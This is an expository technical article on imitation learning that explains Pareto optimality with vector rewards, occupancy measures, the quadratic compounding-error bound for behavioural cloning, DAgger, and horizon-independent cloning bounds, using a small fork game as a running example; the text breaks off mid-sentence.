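# Why imitation-learned policies fall short of the Pareto front: compounding errors and occupancy-measure matching

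## Policies, occupancy measures and the Pareto front

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of an expert, a person or program that already does the task well. Engineers use it where a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Driving is a common example because many people can drive but hardly anyone could write down a formula for good driving. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

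Experts do not all want the same thing. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving dataset from two experts, one who prioritizes speed and one who prioritizes safety. Both drive well by their own standards. A single model that learns from both sets of recordings will drive fast in some states and cautiously in others, and another policy may be both faster and safer. A copied policy can also fall short with only one expert, because a small mistake early in a drive can lead to situations that the expert never recorded. Both failures raise the questions of how a copied policy ends up worse than its experts and how much of the loss a better method can recover. Answering them requires a precise definition of "worse" for a task with several goals.

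### Vector rewards and a fork in the road

Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process with vector rewards. The starting state is drawn from a distribution $\nu_0$. At each step, the system takes an action $a$ in its current state $s$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on $s$ and $a$. The reward is a list of $d$ numbers, one per objective, so $d = 2$ for the two drivers. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. It is stationary if these probabilities stay the same over time, and deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1.

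The return vector $J(\pi)$ collects the expected total reward on each objective:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. We can interpret it as the probability that the task continues for another step, so the expected length of the task is $1/(1-\gamma)$. This length is the horizon, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. If a task has a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon is $H$.

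A small game illustrates this. Each episode starts at a fork with probability 0.8, or at L or R with probability 0.1 each. From the fork, the player chooses to move to L or R, and each such move has a 0.1 probability of ending the episode without reward. At L, the player can either leave, which gives reward (1, 0) and ends the episode, or return to the fork without risk. The options at R are the same, except that leaving gives (0, 1). The game needs no discounting because every move from the fork may end the episode, so under any policy the episode ends with probability 1.

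Expert A cares only about the first number and always heads for L's exit, even from R. Starting at L, A collects 1. Starting at the fork, A collects 0.9 on average, and starting at R also 0.9, because the walk back costs nothing. The total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Suppose a player does the same as A except for leaving at R when an episode happens to start there. That player gives up 0.09 on the first objective and gains 0.1 on the second. Expert B mirrors A. The game has eight deterministic policies:

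| At the fork | At L | At R | Return vector | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | leave | go back | (0.91, 0) | expert A |
| left | leave | leave | (0.82, 0.1) | |
| right | leave | leave | (0.1, 0.82) | |
| right | go back | leave | (0, 0.91) | expert B |
| right | leave | go back | (0.1, 0) | |
| left | go back | leave | (0, 0.1) | |
| left or right | go back | go back | (0, 0) | |

### Domination and the front

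One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no policy dominates, and a policy whose return vector lies on it is Pareto-optimal. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) notes that anyone whose satisfaction rises with each objective will prefer the dominating policy, whatever their priorities. In the fork game, the first four rows of the table are on the front, and expert A's policy dominates the fifth.

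The oldest way to find such policies is scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and maximises the weighted sum of rewards. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, a player at R compares $0.9w$ for going back with $1-w$ for leaving. Going back is better when $w$ exceeds 10/19, or about 0.526, so every weight from there up to 1 produces expert A. Weights between 0.5 and 0.526 produce the second row, and weights below 0.5 mirror this pattern. Someone who watches A play can infer only that A's weight is above 0.526.

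*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that scalarisation can in principle reach the whole front. With strictly positive weights, the best policy is always Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some set of weights that are non-negative and not all zero. An experiment in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows why the first result needs strictly positive weights. It used a simulated three-lane highway with separate rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The "Fast" expert had the best possible speed score, but it hit other cars 1.1 times a second and left the road 10 times a second. One of the paper's algorithms is designed to do no worse than the expert on any of the three rewards. With "Fast" as its teacher, it matched the expert's speed score of 10 and averaged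 9.83 against the expert's 8.25 over 10,000 random weightings. Up to the algorithm's tolerance, "Fast" was therefore a dominated policy, even though it was optimal when all the weight was on speed.

Weights also depend on the units in which rewards are measured. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest sum of rewards, even though that person's favourite policy stays the same. The doubling doesn't change the set of Pareto-optimal policies, because domination compares policies on each objective separately.

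The Pareto front includes more than the four corners. A player who tosses a fair coin at the fork to choose an exit earns (0.46, 0.46), halfway between the second and third rows, and no policy dominates this. Such policies are hard to find by scalarisation because, as Lu and colleagues observe, almost every choice of weights selects a corner, and points between two corners are optimal only when the weight vector is exactly perpendicular to the edge joining them. In the fork game, the coin-tossing policy is optimal only at $w = 0.5$, where every point on that edge gets the same score.

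Röpke and colleagues say that users often prefer deterministic policies to ones like the coin-tossing policy for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability, and the Pareto front of deterministic policies can be non-convex, with points that maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives can't find. Expected returns also don't show how outcomes vary between episodes. The coin-tossing policy averages (0.46, 0.46), but no single episode yields both rewards. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that preferences over the distribution of outcomes matter considerably in applications like autonomous driving, and they extend Pareto optimality from expected returns to whole distributions of returns. The theory of imitation from several experts mostly considers expected returns.

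Pareto optimality also depends on the start distribution. Lu and colleagues distinguish the standard definition, which averages over start states, from a weaker one, which a policy meets unless another policy is at least as good on every objective from every state and better on some objective from some state. In their two-state example, the policy that tosses a coin in both states meets the weaker definition, although its return from one of those states lies in the middle of the achievable range.

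### Occupancy measures

Action probabilities are an awkward thing to do geometry with. A change in what a policy does in one state changes how often it meets all the others, so returns do not simply add up across states. The occupancy measure gets around this by recording how often a policy visits each state-action pair over a whole run:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\big),$$

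where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy finds itself in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor in front makes the entries sum to one. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it the policy's statistical "footprint". Syed and colleagues leave the factor out and work with expected discounted visits, and for the undiscounted fork game plain expected visits are the natural choice. Expert A visits the fork 0.9 times per episode on average, L 0.91 times and R 0.1 times.

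Footprints cannot take just any shape. Whatever arrives at a state must have started there or come from somewhere, which gives one equation per state:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

Zhu and colleagues interpret this flow equation as conservation of probability mass. For expert A, the fork balances because 0.8 episodes start there and 0.1 return from R. L receives 0.1 from episodes that start there and 0.9 × 0.9 from the fork.

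Once the footprint is known, the return on any objective is a weighted sum of its entries:

$$J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

This follows from swapping the order of summation in the definition of $J_i$, and much of the theory of imitation rests on it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times half the summed absolute difference between their occupancy measures. This bound holds for every objective simultaneously, including those unknown to the learner, so a learner that reproduces an expert's occupancy measure also reproduces the expert's trade-off among the objectives.

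Nothing is lost in going from policies to footprints, at least on states that the policy visits. Given any non-negative $\mu$ that satisfies the flow equation, define

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

Syed and colleagues prove that $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of this policy. They substitute the formula into the flow equation to show that $\mu$ solves a linear system specific to $\pi$, which the true occupancy measure of $\pi$ also solves. The system has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, because the difference between two solutions would be a flow with no source that shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ at every step, so it has to be zero. (In the fork game, the chance of the episode ending shrinks the flow instead of $\gamma$.) In a state that the policy never visits, the ratio is 0/0, and any action probabilities will do. The match between policies and occupancy measures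 is one to one only for stationary policies, since a policy that also depends on its history can have the same occupancy measure as a stationary one. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes this caveat for tasks scored by long-run averages.

When policies are mixed, the ratio form weights each one in a state by how often it visits that state. If a fair coin toss before each episode decides whether to follow expert A or the policy in the third row of the table throughout, the return is the average of the two, (0.505, 0.41). By Syed and colleagues' result, some stationary policy earns the same return, and the formula gives that policy. Expert A rarely reaches R and always goes back, while the other policy often reaches R and always leaves, so the equivalent stationary policy goes back from R with probability 0.05/0.46, about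 0.11. A policy that instead averages the two policies' action probabilities equally in every state goes back half the time and earns (0.594, 0.297). Both points lie below the front, as do both kinds of average of A with B.

### Why the achievable returns form a polytope

The flow equation is linear, so any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid and belongs to some stationary policy. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the set of achievable return vectors is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the segment between any two of its members. Lu and colleagues give this argument as the second of two proofs, and remark that researchers had assumed for more than a decade that the return sets of stationary policies were irregular in shape.

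With finitely many states and actions, the set of achievable return vectors is a convex polytope whose corners are return vectors of deterministic policies, so it has no curved edges. Lu and colleagues also show that if two policies differ in a single state, any blend of them in that state has a return vector on the straight segment between theirs. Removing a policy's randomness one state at a time therefore expresses its return vector as an average of vectors from policies that randomise less, until only deterministic policies are left. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so every achievable return vector is an average of points from the same finite set. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove the same polytope result for discounted tasks in which every state can be a start state.

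For the fork game, the polytope is a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (0.91, 0), (0.82, 0.1), (0.1, 0.82) and (0, 0.91). The Pareto front consists of the three edges that face up and to the right. Moving from one corner of the front to the next changes the policy's action in a single state, and Li and colleagues find the same pattern in almost all such processes.

### Two ways to miss the expert

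A learner that copies expert A in every state but one can end up far below the front or on it, depending on the state. If it errs at the fork, it goes right to R, goes back as A would, and repeats this until the episode ends, for a return of (0.1, 0). If it errs at R, it leaves instead of going back as A would, and earns (0.82, 0.1). This is 0.09 worse than A's return under A's preferences, but it is on the front, and someone with $w = 0.51$ would choose this policy.

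An imitation-learned policy can fall below the Pareto front, or it can land on the front at a trade-off the expert did not choose. A guarantee against the first outcome does not rule out the second. Nobody with sensible preferences can want a policy below the front, but a different trade-off is an error only if the user wanted a faithful copy of A rather than any policy on the front.

Learned policies are never exact, so theorems about them allow a margin. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call a policy ε-Pareto if no other policy improves every objective by at least ε and at least one objective by strictly more than ε. When ε is zero, this is ordinary Pareto optimality. The formula printed beside their worded definition omits the "no", but Alamdari and colleagues give an equivalent of the worded definition that includes the negation.

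A learner meets this standard if its return is within ε of a Pareto-optimal expert's on every objective. If another policy beat the learner by at least ε on every objective and by more than ε on one, it would do at least as well as the expert on every objective and better on at least one. It would then dominate the expert, which is impossible because the expert is Pareto-optimal. This argument requires only that the learner fall no more than ε below the expert on any objective, so the learner may exceed the expert by any amount.

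The converse does not hold, so a guarantee that a policy is ε-Pareto is weaker than a bound on its loss relative to a particular expert. Expert B's policy is ε-Pareto with ε = 0 but is worthless as a copy of A. A less extreme example is a policy that earns (0.86, 0), which exists by convexity and earns 0.05 less than A on the only objective A cares about. Another policy counts against it only if it improves both objectives together, and the front leaves room to improve each by only about 0.026. The policy is therefore 0.027-Pareto, although its shortfall for A is nearly twice that.

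### Cloning, and what a learner may ask for

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem: the state is the input, the expert's action is the correct answer. Given recorded pairs $(s_n, a_n)$, the learner picks

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{n}\log \pi(a_n \mid s_n),$$

the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. In a game with a handful of states, the solution is just the share of each action among the expert's recorded choices in each state. In a state that the recordings lack, the formula has nothing to say and the learner's behaviour is arbitrary. Expert A reaches R only in episodes that begin there. In ten recorded episodes the chance that R never appears is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, and a clone from such recordings may well leave at R.

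How much a learner can do about this depends on what it has access to. In the most restrictive setting, it has only the expert's recordings. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues study this setting, where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the start distribution. In a less restrictive setting, the learner can act in the environment and observe where its own policy leads, but it doesn't see rewards. Syed and colleagues go further and give the learner the transition probabilities. In either of these last two settings, the learner can compare its own occupancy measure with the expert's. In the fork game, it could discover that going back from R leads to states where A's recordings do show what to do, and that leaving at R produces an exit A never used. In the least restrictive setting, the learner can ask the expert questions during training. When it reaches R, it asks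 A for the right action there and adds the answer to its data.

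## Compounding error: how small mistakes grow with the length of the task

Engineers can test a clone as they would any classifier, by holding back some of the expert's recordings and measuring the percentage of cases in which the clone picks a different action, called its test error. For a program that labels unrelated photographs, a 1 per cent test error means about one wrong label in a hundred, and a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. A policy's actions, however, affect which states it reaches later. A mistake may take a clone to a state that no recording contains, where the 1 per cent figure no longer applies, or to one from which even the expert could get no further reward. Compounding error is the growth of the loss in return beyond what the individual copying mistakes would cause by themselves.

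Compounding error is also narrower than covariate shift, the statistical term for any difference between the inputs in a model's training data and its inputs in use. If the recordings of a driver all come from summer, the first snow is a covariate shift, and it is just as large for a good clone as for a bad one. In compounding, the clone's own mistakes cause the shift, so it would never happen to a perfect clone. A shift can also have little effect on driving performance, as when a car drifts a metre from the centre of the lane, passing through unfamiliar states, and then steers back.

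The problem appeared early in the history of self-driving vehicles. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* presented a neural network that produced a steering direction from camera and laser rangefinder images. It was trained on simulated road scenes. A later version learned in about five minutes from a person driving the test van. But a person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there, as Pomerleau pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres out of place or 6 degrees off course, and used a simple steering model to calculate the correct response for each. This worked because the geometry of a camera above a flat road is known. Most tasks have no such formula for what the expert would do in a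 state the expert never visited.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized this observation in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Supervised learning theory usually assumes that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, which fails when a policy influences its own future inputs. Ross and Bagnell proved that errors then compound, and that the resulting bound on the loss relative to the expert grows with the square of the horizon.

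### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert and clone are both deterministic. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in the state the expert visits at step $j$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_j$ over the $H$ steps. Then $\epsilon$ is the test error discussed earlier, measured with unlimited test data.

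We can run the expert and note the first step at which the clone would have acted differently. Until that step, the two policies produce the same runs with the same probabilities. The probability that the clone has made a mistake by step $h$ therefore equals the probability that the expert's run contains a disagreement by step $h$, which is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_h$.

Runs without a mistake up to step $h$ give both policies the same reward at that step. In the remaining runs, the clone might earn 0 where the expert earns 1. The expected loss at step $h$ is therefore at most the probability of a mistake by then, and adding up the steps gives

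$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\epsilon_j \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{H}(H-j+1)\,\epsilon_j \;\le\; H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\epsilon_j \;=\; \epsilon H^2 .$$

The loss can't exceed $H$, so the full bound is $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the third expression is $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$, about half the bound. The loss approaches $\epsilon H^2$ only if the mistakes come early. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote the 2010 example of a task where this happens. There, the clone's expected total cost equals that of a policy that fails for the whole task with probability $\epsilon H$ and otherwise matches the expert.

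Assuming rewards between 0 and 1 only sets the scale. The expert need not be deterministic. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves the same bound for random policies if $\epsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is half their summed absolute difference. But $\epsilon$ must be the true error rate on the expert's states, since a clone can make no errors on its training data and many elsewhere. The derivation is pessimistic because it counts every step after the first mistake as a total loss, as if a driver who drifted out of lane once earned no reward for the rest of the journey.

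For discounted tasks, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove this in two steps. First, if the clone's action probabilities differ from the expert's by $\epsilon$ on average over the expert's states, the two occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation distance. Second, bounding the difference in returns from the difference in occupancy measures adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

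Their example of a task that comes close to the bound has three states. From the start state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to a state that gives −1 at every step. The expert picks the good action with probability 0.9 and the clone with probability 0.85. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the start state makes up a hundredth of the expert's occupancy measure, so $\epsilon$ is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, and a test error averaged over all states would make the clone look almost perfect. But the expert's return is 79.2 and the clone's is 69.3, a gap of 9.9, while the bound for rewards between −1 and 1 is 10.

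### What one wrong action costs

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step until the first mistake and nothing from then on, and a clone has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step. The clone receives the reward at step $t$ with probability $0.99^t$, so its expected return is $0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^H$. The table compares its loss with that of an equally accurate clone in a task where a mistake loses only that step's reward.

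| Horizon | Expert's return | Loss if the first mistake ends all reward | Loss if a mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

In the third column, a tenfold increase in length, from 10 to 100 steps, multiplies the loss by about 70. The growth slows after that only because the loss is approaching its maximum. In the last column, the loss is 1 per cent at every length.

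Many tasks lie in between. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of wrong outputs follows the formula for a bit that flips with each mistake, so a second mistake undoes the first. At a 1 per cent error rate, the formula gives about 0.52 wrong outputs in a sequence of 10 and 29 in a sequence of 100. These accidental corrections make little difference at first because a second mistake is rare in a short sequence.

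Recoverability puts a number on this difference between tasks. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it through $Q_h(s,a)$, the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later choice:

$$u = \max_{s,a,h}\big(Q_h(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q_h(s,a)\big)_+ .$$

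The subscript plus means that negative differences count as zero. In the task where the first mistake ends all reward, $u = H$, because a wrong first action forfeits everything. In the other task $u = 1$. (A small $u$ means that the task is forgiving, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.)

Ross and colleagues prove that a policy loses at most $uH\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is its error rate on the states it visits itself. The proof compares a policy that follows the learner for $t$ steps and then the expert with one that follows the learner for $t+1$ steps and then the expert. The two differ only in whether the expert or the learner chooses the action at step $t+1$. If the learner's action is wrong, the second policy loses at most $u$ more than the first, and otherwise they lose the same amount. Adding up these differences over all $H$ steps gives the bound.

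The change from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon'$ matters a great deal. In the fork game, expert A always heads for the exit at L. A single right turn at the fork, followed by A's usual play, lowers A's expected reward from the fork by only 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.81. But a clone that always turns right at the fork and otherwise copies A keeps coming back there. It visits the fork nine times per episode on average, compared with 0.9 times for A, so its expected reward per episode is 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 lower than A's 0.91.

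If a clone acts wrongly in every state outside the recordings, its loss can grow quadratically even in a task where the expert could repair each mistake at once. Ross and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planning algorithm. The planner jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings didn't show what to do when Mario was right up against one, and the clone often got stuck there.

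### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

If the trouble is that the clone has no data on the states its mistakes lead to, an obvious remedy is to collect some. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does this in rounds:

1. Let the expert act, record the states and actions, and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it visits.
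3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states, whatever the policy did there.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

A variant lets the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

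The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new loss in every round. DAgger trains each new policy on all the data collected so far. If the losses are bounded and strongly convex, its average loss over many rounds is close to that of the best single policy in the class. Each round's loss is the current policy's error on roughly the states it visits, so if the average is low, at least one policy must have a low error on its own states. This error is the $\epsilon'$ in the recoverability theorem. That policy's loss relative to the expert is therefore at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. This requires on the order of $uH$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if each round collects unlimited data. With a fixed number of runs per round, the bound from Ross and colleagues requires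 on the order of $u^2H^2$ rounds.

The loss grows in proportion to the horizon $H$ when $u$ is a small constant, but it still grows in proportion to $H^2$ when $u$ is of order $H$.

Two video-game experiments fit this account. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned to steer from a human's demonstrations on a track from which the kart could fall. Cloning more of the human's laps did not reduce the falls, and Ross and colleagues attributed this to the laps being so similar that they taught nothing about recovering. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. Both methods trained the same kind of linear controller, so a controller too simple for the track does not explain the clone's falls. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, cloning stopped improving as the data grew, while DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980, or 3,030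 when the planner kept making some of the choices in the early rounds.

The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, in which a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, DAgger 85.5 per cent, and ignoring the previous letter 82 per cent. Only a small part of the input depends on the program's guesses, because the image of the next letter is the same whatever the last guess was.

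DAgger needs an expert who is available to label new states throughout training. The Mario experiment used about 100,000 labels, from 20 rounds of 5,000 data points each. This was practical because the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A human expert would have to name the right action in each of the many states that the learner's mistakes led to. Foster and colleagues note that such access to an expert can be costly or infeasible in many applications, and that learning from fixed recordings remains the dominant practice.

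### How many recordings cloning needs

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate and doesn't establish whether a clone trained on plenty of recordings would have it. Rajaraman and colleagues criticize Ross and Bagnell's example on these grounds, because a clone that has seen one recording of the expert in that example loses nothing. They ask instead how much a learner must lose when it has $N$ recorded episodes, in a task with a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and an expert who may act differently in the same state at different steps.

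For a deterministic expert, the clone copies every choice it has seen, so it can err only in states that the recordings lack at that step. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step $t$ with probability $p$. All $N$ recordings miss this with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the state adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error rate. This product is small for common states, which the recordings almost certainly contain, and also for very rare ones, which hardly matter. It peaks at $p = 1/(N+1)$ and never exceeds $4/(9N)$. Summing over the states gives an expected error rate of at most $4|\mathcal{S}|/(9N)$, and the quadratic bound turns this into a loss of order

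$$\min\Big\{H,\; \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}\Big\}.$$

With 100 states and 100 steps, 10,000 recordings guarantee only that the expected loss is below about 44 out of 100. With a million recordings, the bound falls to 0.44. If the expert's policy is stochastic, Rajaraman and colleagues obtain the same rate with an extra factor of $\log N$.

They also prove that no learner can do better in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The task they use in the proof has one common state, many rare states with probability exactly $1/(N+1)$ each, and a bad state that gives no reward and can't be left. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and draws the next state independently with the same probabilities. Any other action leads to the bad state. At each step, about 37 per cent of the rare states are missing from the recordings, and the learner has to guess when it reaches one of them.

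This is the task where the first mistake ends all reward, with an error rate that the learner can't avoid. For example, with 54 rare states, two actions and 999 recordings, the chance of meeting a state missing from the recordings is about 2 per cent per step, and half the guesses are wrong. The error rate is then 1 per cent, and the expected loss over 100 steps is about 37, as in the table. (The same rare-state construction returns in lower bounds for learning from several experts.)

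Querying the expert during training would not help here. Suppose the learner gets $N$ episodes in the environment and may ask for the expert's action at every state it visits. As soon as it departs from the expert's advice, it falls into the bad state, where there is nothing left to learn. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces the same data as $N$ recordings. This is consistent with the guarantee for DAgger, since $u = H$ in this task and the bound $uH\epsilon_N$ is therefore quadratic in $H$ too.

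The hard task requires an expert that can act differently in the same state at different steps. If the expert's policy were the same at every step, a recording that passes through a state at step 3 would also show what to do there at step 70. For deterministic experts with such a policy, Foster and colleagues show that cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the extra factor of $H$ if the policy class contains the expert. The finite-state bounds do not apply to tasks with continuous actions, where small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

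### What compounding does to a return vector

These bounds are for a single reward, but their derivations barely depend on it. Xu and colleagues first bound the shift in the occupancy measure without using the reward, and the same shift changes the returns on all the objectives. If the rewards on each objective lie between 0 and 1, the clone's return is therefore within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the expert's on every objective, or within $\epsilon H^2$ for a task of fixed length $H$.

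If the expert is Pareto-optimal, this makes the clone an ε-Pareto policy with a margin of $\epsilon H^2$, where this second $\epsilon$ is the per-step error. At a 1 per cent error rate, the margin is 1 for a task of 10 steps. For a task of 100 steps it is 100, the largest possible return, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

The bound limits how far the clone can end up from the expert but leaves the direction open. To find the direction, the cost of a wrong action has to become a vector too:

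$$c(s,a) = Q(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q(s,a),$$

with one entry per objective and the expert in control after the action, as before. A negative entry is a gain. The handover argument then gives an exact result: the expert's return vector minus the clone's equals the expected sum of these cost vectors along the clone's own run.

An unrecoverable mistake usually lowers the return on every objective. Suppose a driver receives a reward of 0.8 per step for speed and 0.4 for comfort, and a crash ends both. Over 100 steps, the expert's return is (80, 40). A cloned policy with a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each step gets about (50.2, 25.1). The ratio of speed to comfort is the same, but both returns are 37 per cent lower, so the expert's policy dominates the clone. If the second objective were saving fuel, the expert might not dominate, because a car stops using fuel after it crashes.

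If an expert with other priorities would take the wrong action, the cost vector can have both positive and negative entries. For example, if a clone of a fast driver stays behind a lorry that the driver would overtake, it loses time but may be safer. In the fork game, leaving at R makes expert A lose 0.9 on the first objective and gain 1 on the second. The cost vector is therefore (0.9, −1), which is why the clone that errs only at R stays on the Pareto front.

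Agreement with another expert does not guarantee this, however. Expert B turns right at the fork, but for a clone that otherwise follows A, each right turn has the cost vector (0.09, 0), a loss in the first objective with no gain in the second. Turning right helps B because B then leaves at R, whereas a clone of A walks back to the fork.

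## When cloning does not get worse with the horizon

The quadratic bound on a clone's loss combines two estimates. A clone trained on $N$ recordings can have an error rate of order $1/N$ per step, and an error rate of $\epsilon$ can reduce the total reward by as much as $\epsilon H^2$. Some tasks attain each estimate, but Foster and colleagues showed that, for a large family of policies, no task attains both. With these policies, a clone needs no more recordings in a long task than in a short one to keep the same share of the reward.

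The analysis assumes only that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number $R$, which separates the length of a task from the size of its total reward. A game that gives a reward of 1 for a win at the end has $R = 1$ at any length, and such rewards are called sparse. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$, the number of steps, and the rewards are called dense.

### Counting runs instead of steps

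In the simplest case, the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies. We assume that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, which is called realisability. For each policy in $\Pi$, let $\rho$ be the probability that a run by the expert contains at least one state where the policy would act differently.

If a policy has $\rho > x$, the probability that it agrees with all $N$ recordings is at most $(1-x)^N$, which is below $e^{-xN}$. There are $|\Pi|$ policies, so the probability that any policy with $\rho > x$ fits all the recordings is at most $|\Pi| e^{-xN}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $x$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that fits all the recordings has

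$$\rho \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

As in the quadratic bound, only runs with a disagreement can contribute to the clone's loss, so the loss is at most $R\rho$, a bound that does not contain $H$.

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on $\rho$ is 0.0099. The clone loses at most about 1 per cent of $R$, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. The older argument treats 0.0099 as a bound on the error rate per step and multiplies it by $H$, which gives a maximum loss of 99 per cent of $R$ for a task of 100 steps.

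The two arguments differ in how they treat the spread of mistakes over runs. In a task of 100 steps, a clone with an error rate of 1 per cent might disagree with the expert at every step of one run in a hundred, which loses at most 1 per cent of $R$ on average. It might instead disagree once in every run, which can lose nearly all of $R$ if the disagreement comes early. But a single recording of the expert is enough to rule out a policy that disagrees in every run.

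### What the logarithmic loss measures

This argument doesn't cover policies that give probabilities, as most neural networks do. For these, Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which adds up $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all the recorded steps. Minimising it is the form of cloning introduced at the start. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the policy with the lowest loss is also the one that makes the whole recordings most probable. The probability of a run $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is

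$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(\tau) = \nu_0(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h \mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

and only the middle factor depends on the policy. The learner can therefore fit the distribution of whole runs without knowing the transition probabilities.

Statisticians have long had guarantees for this type of estimate, stated in terms of the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions:

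$$D^2(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q}) = \sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{Q}(\tau)}\Big)^2 .$$

The squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no run in common. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, the squared distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over runs is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

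A deterministic expert gives probability zero to every run with an action it would not take. Whatever probability the clone gives to such runs therefore counts in full towards the squared distance. By the first-mistake argument behind the quadratic bound, this probability equals $\rho$. Foster and colleagues' theorem, which leaves some room in the constants, is

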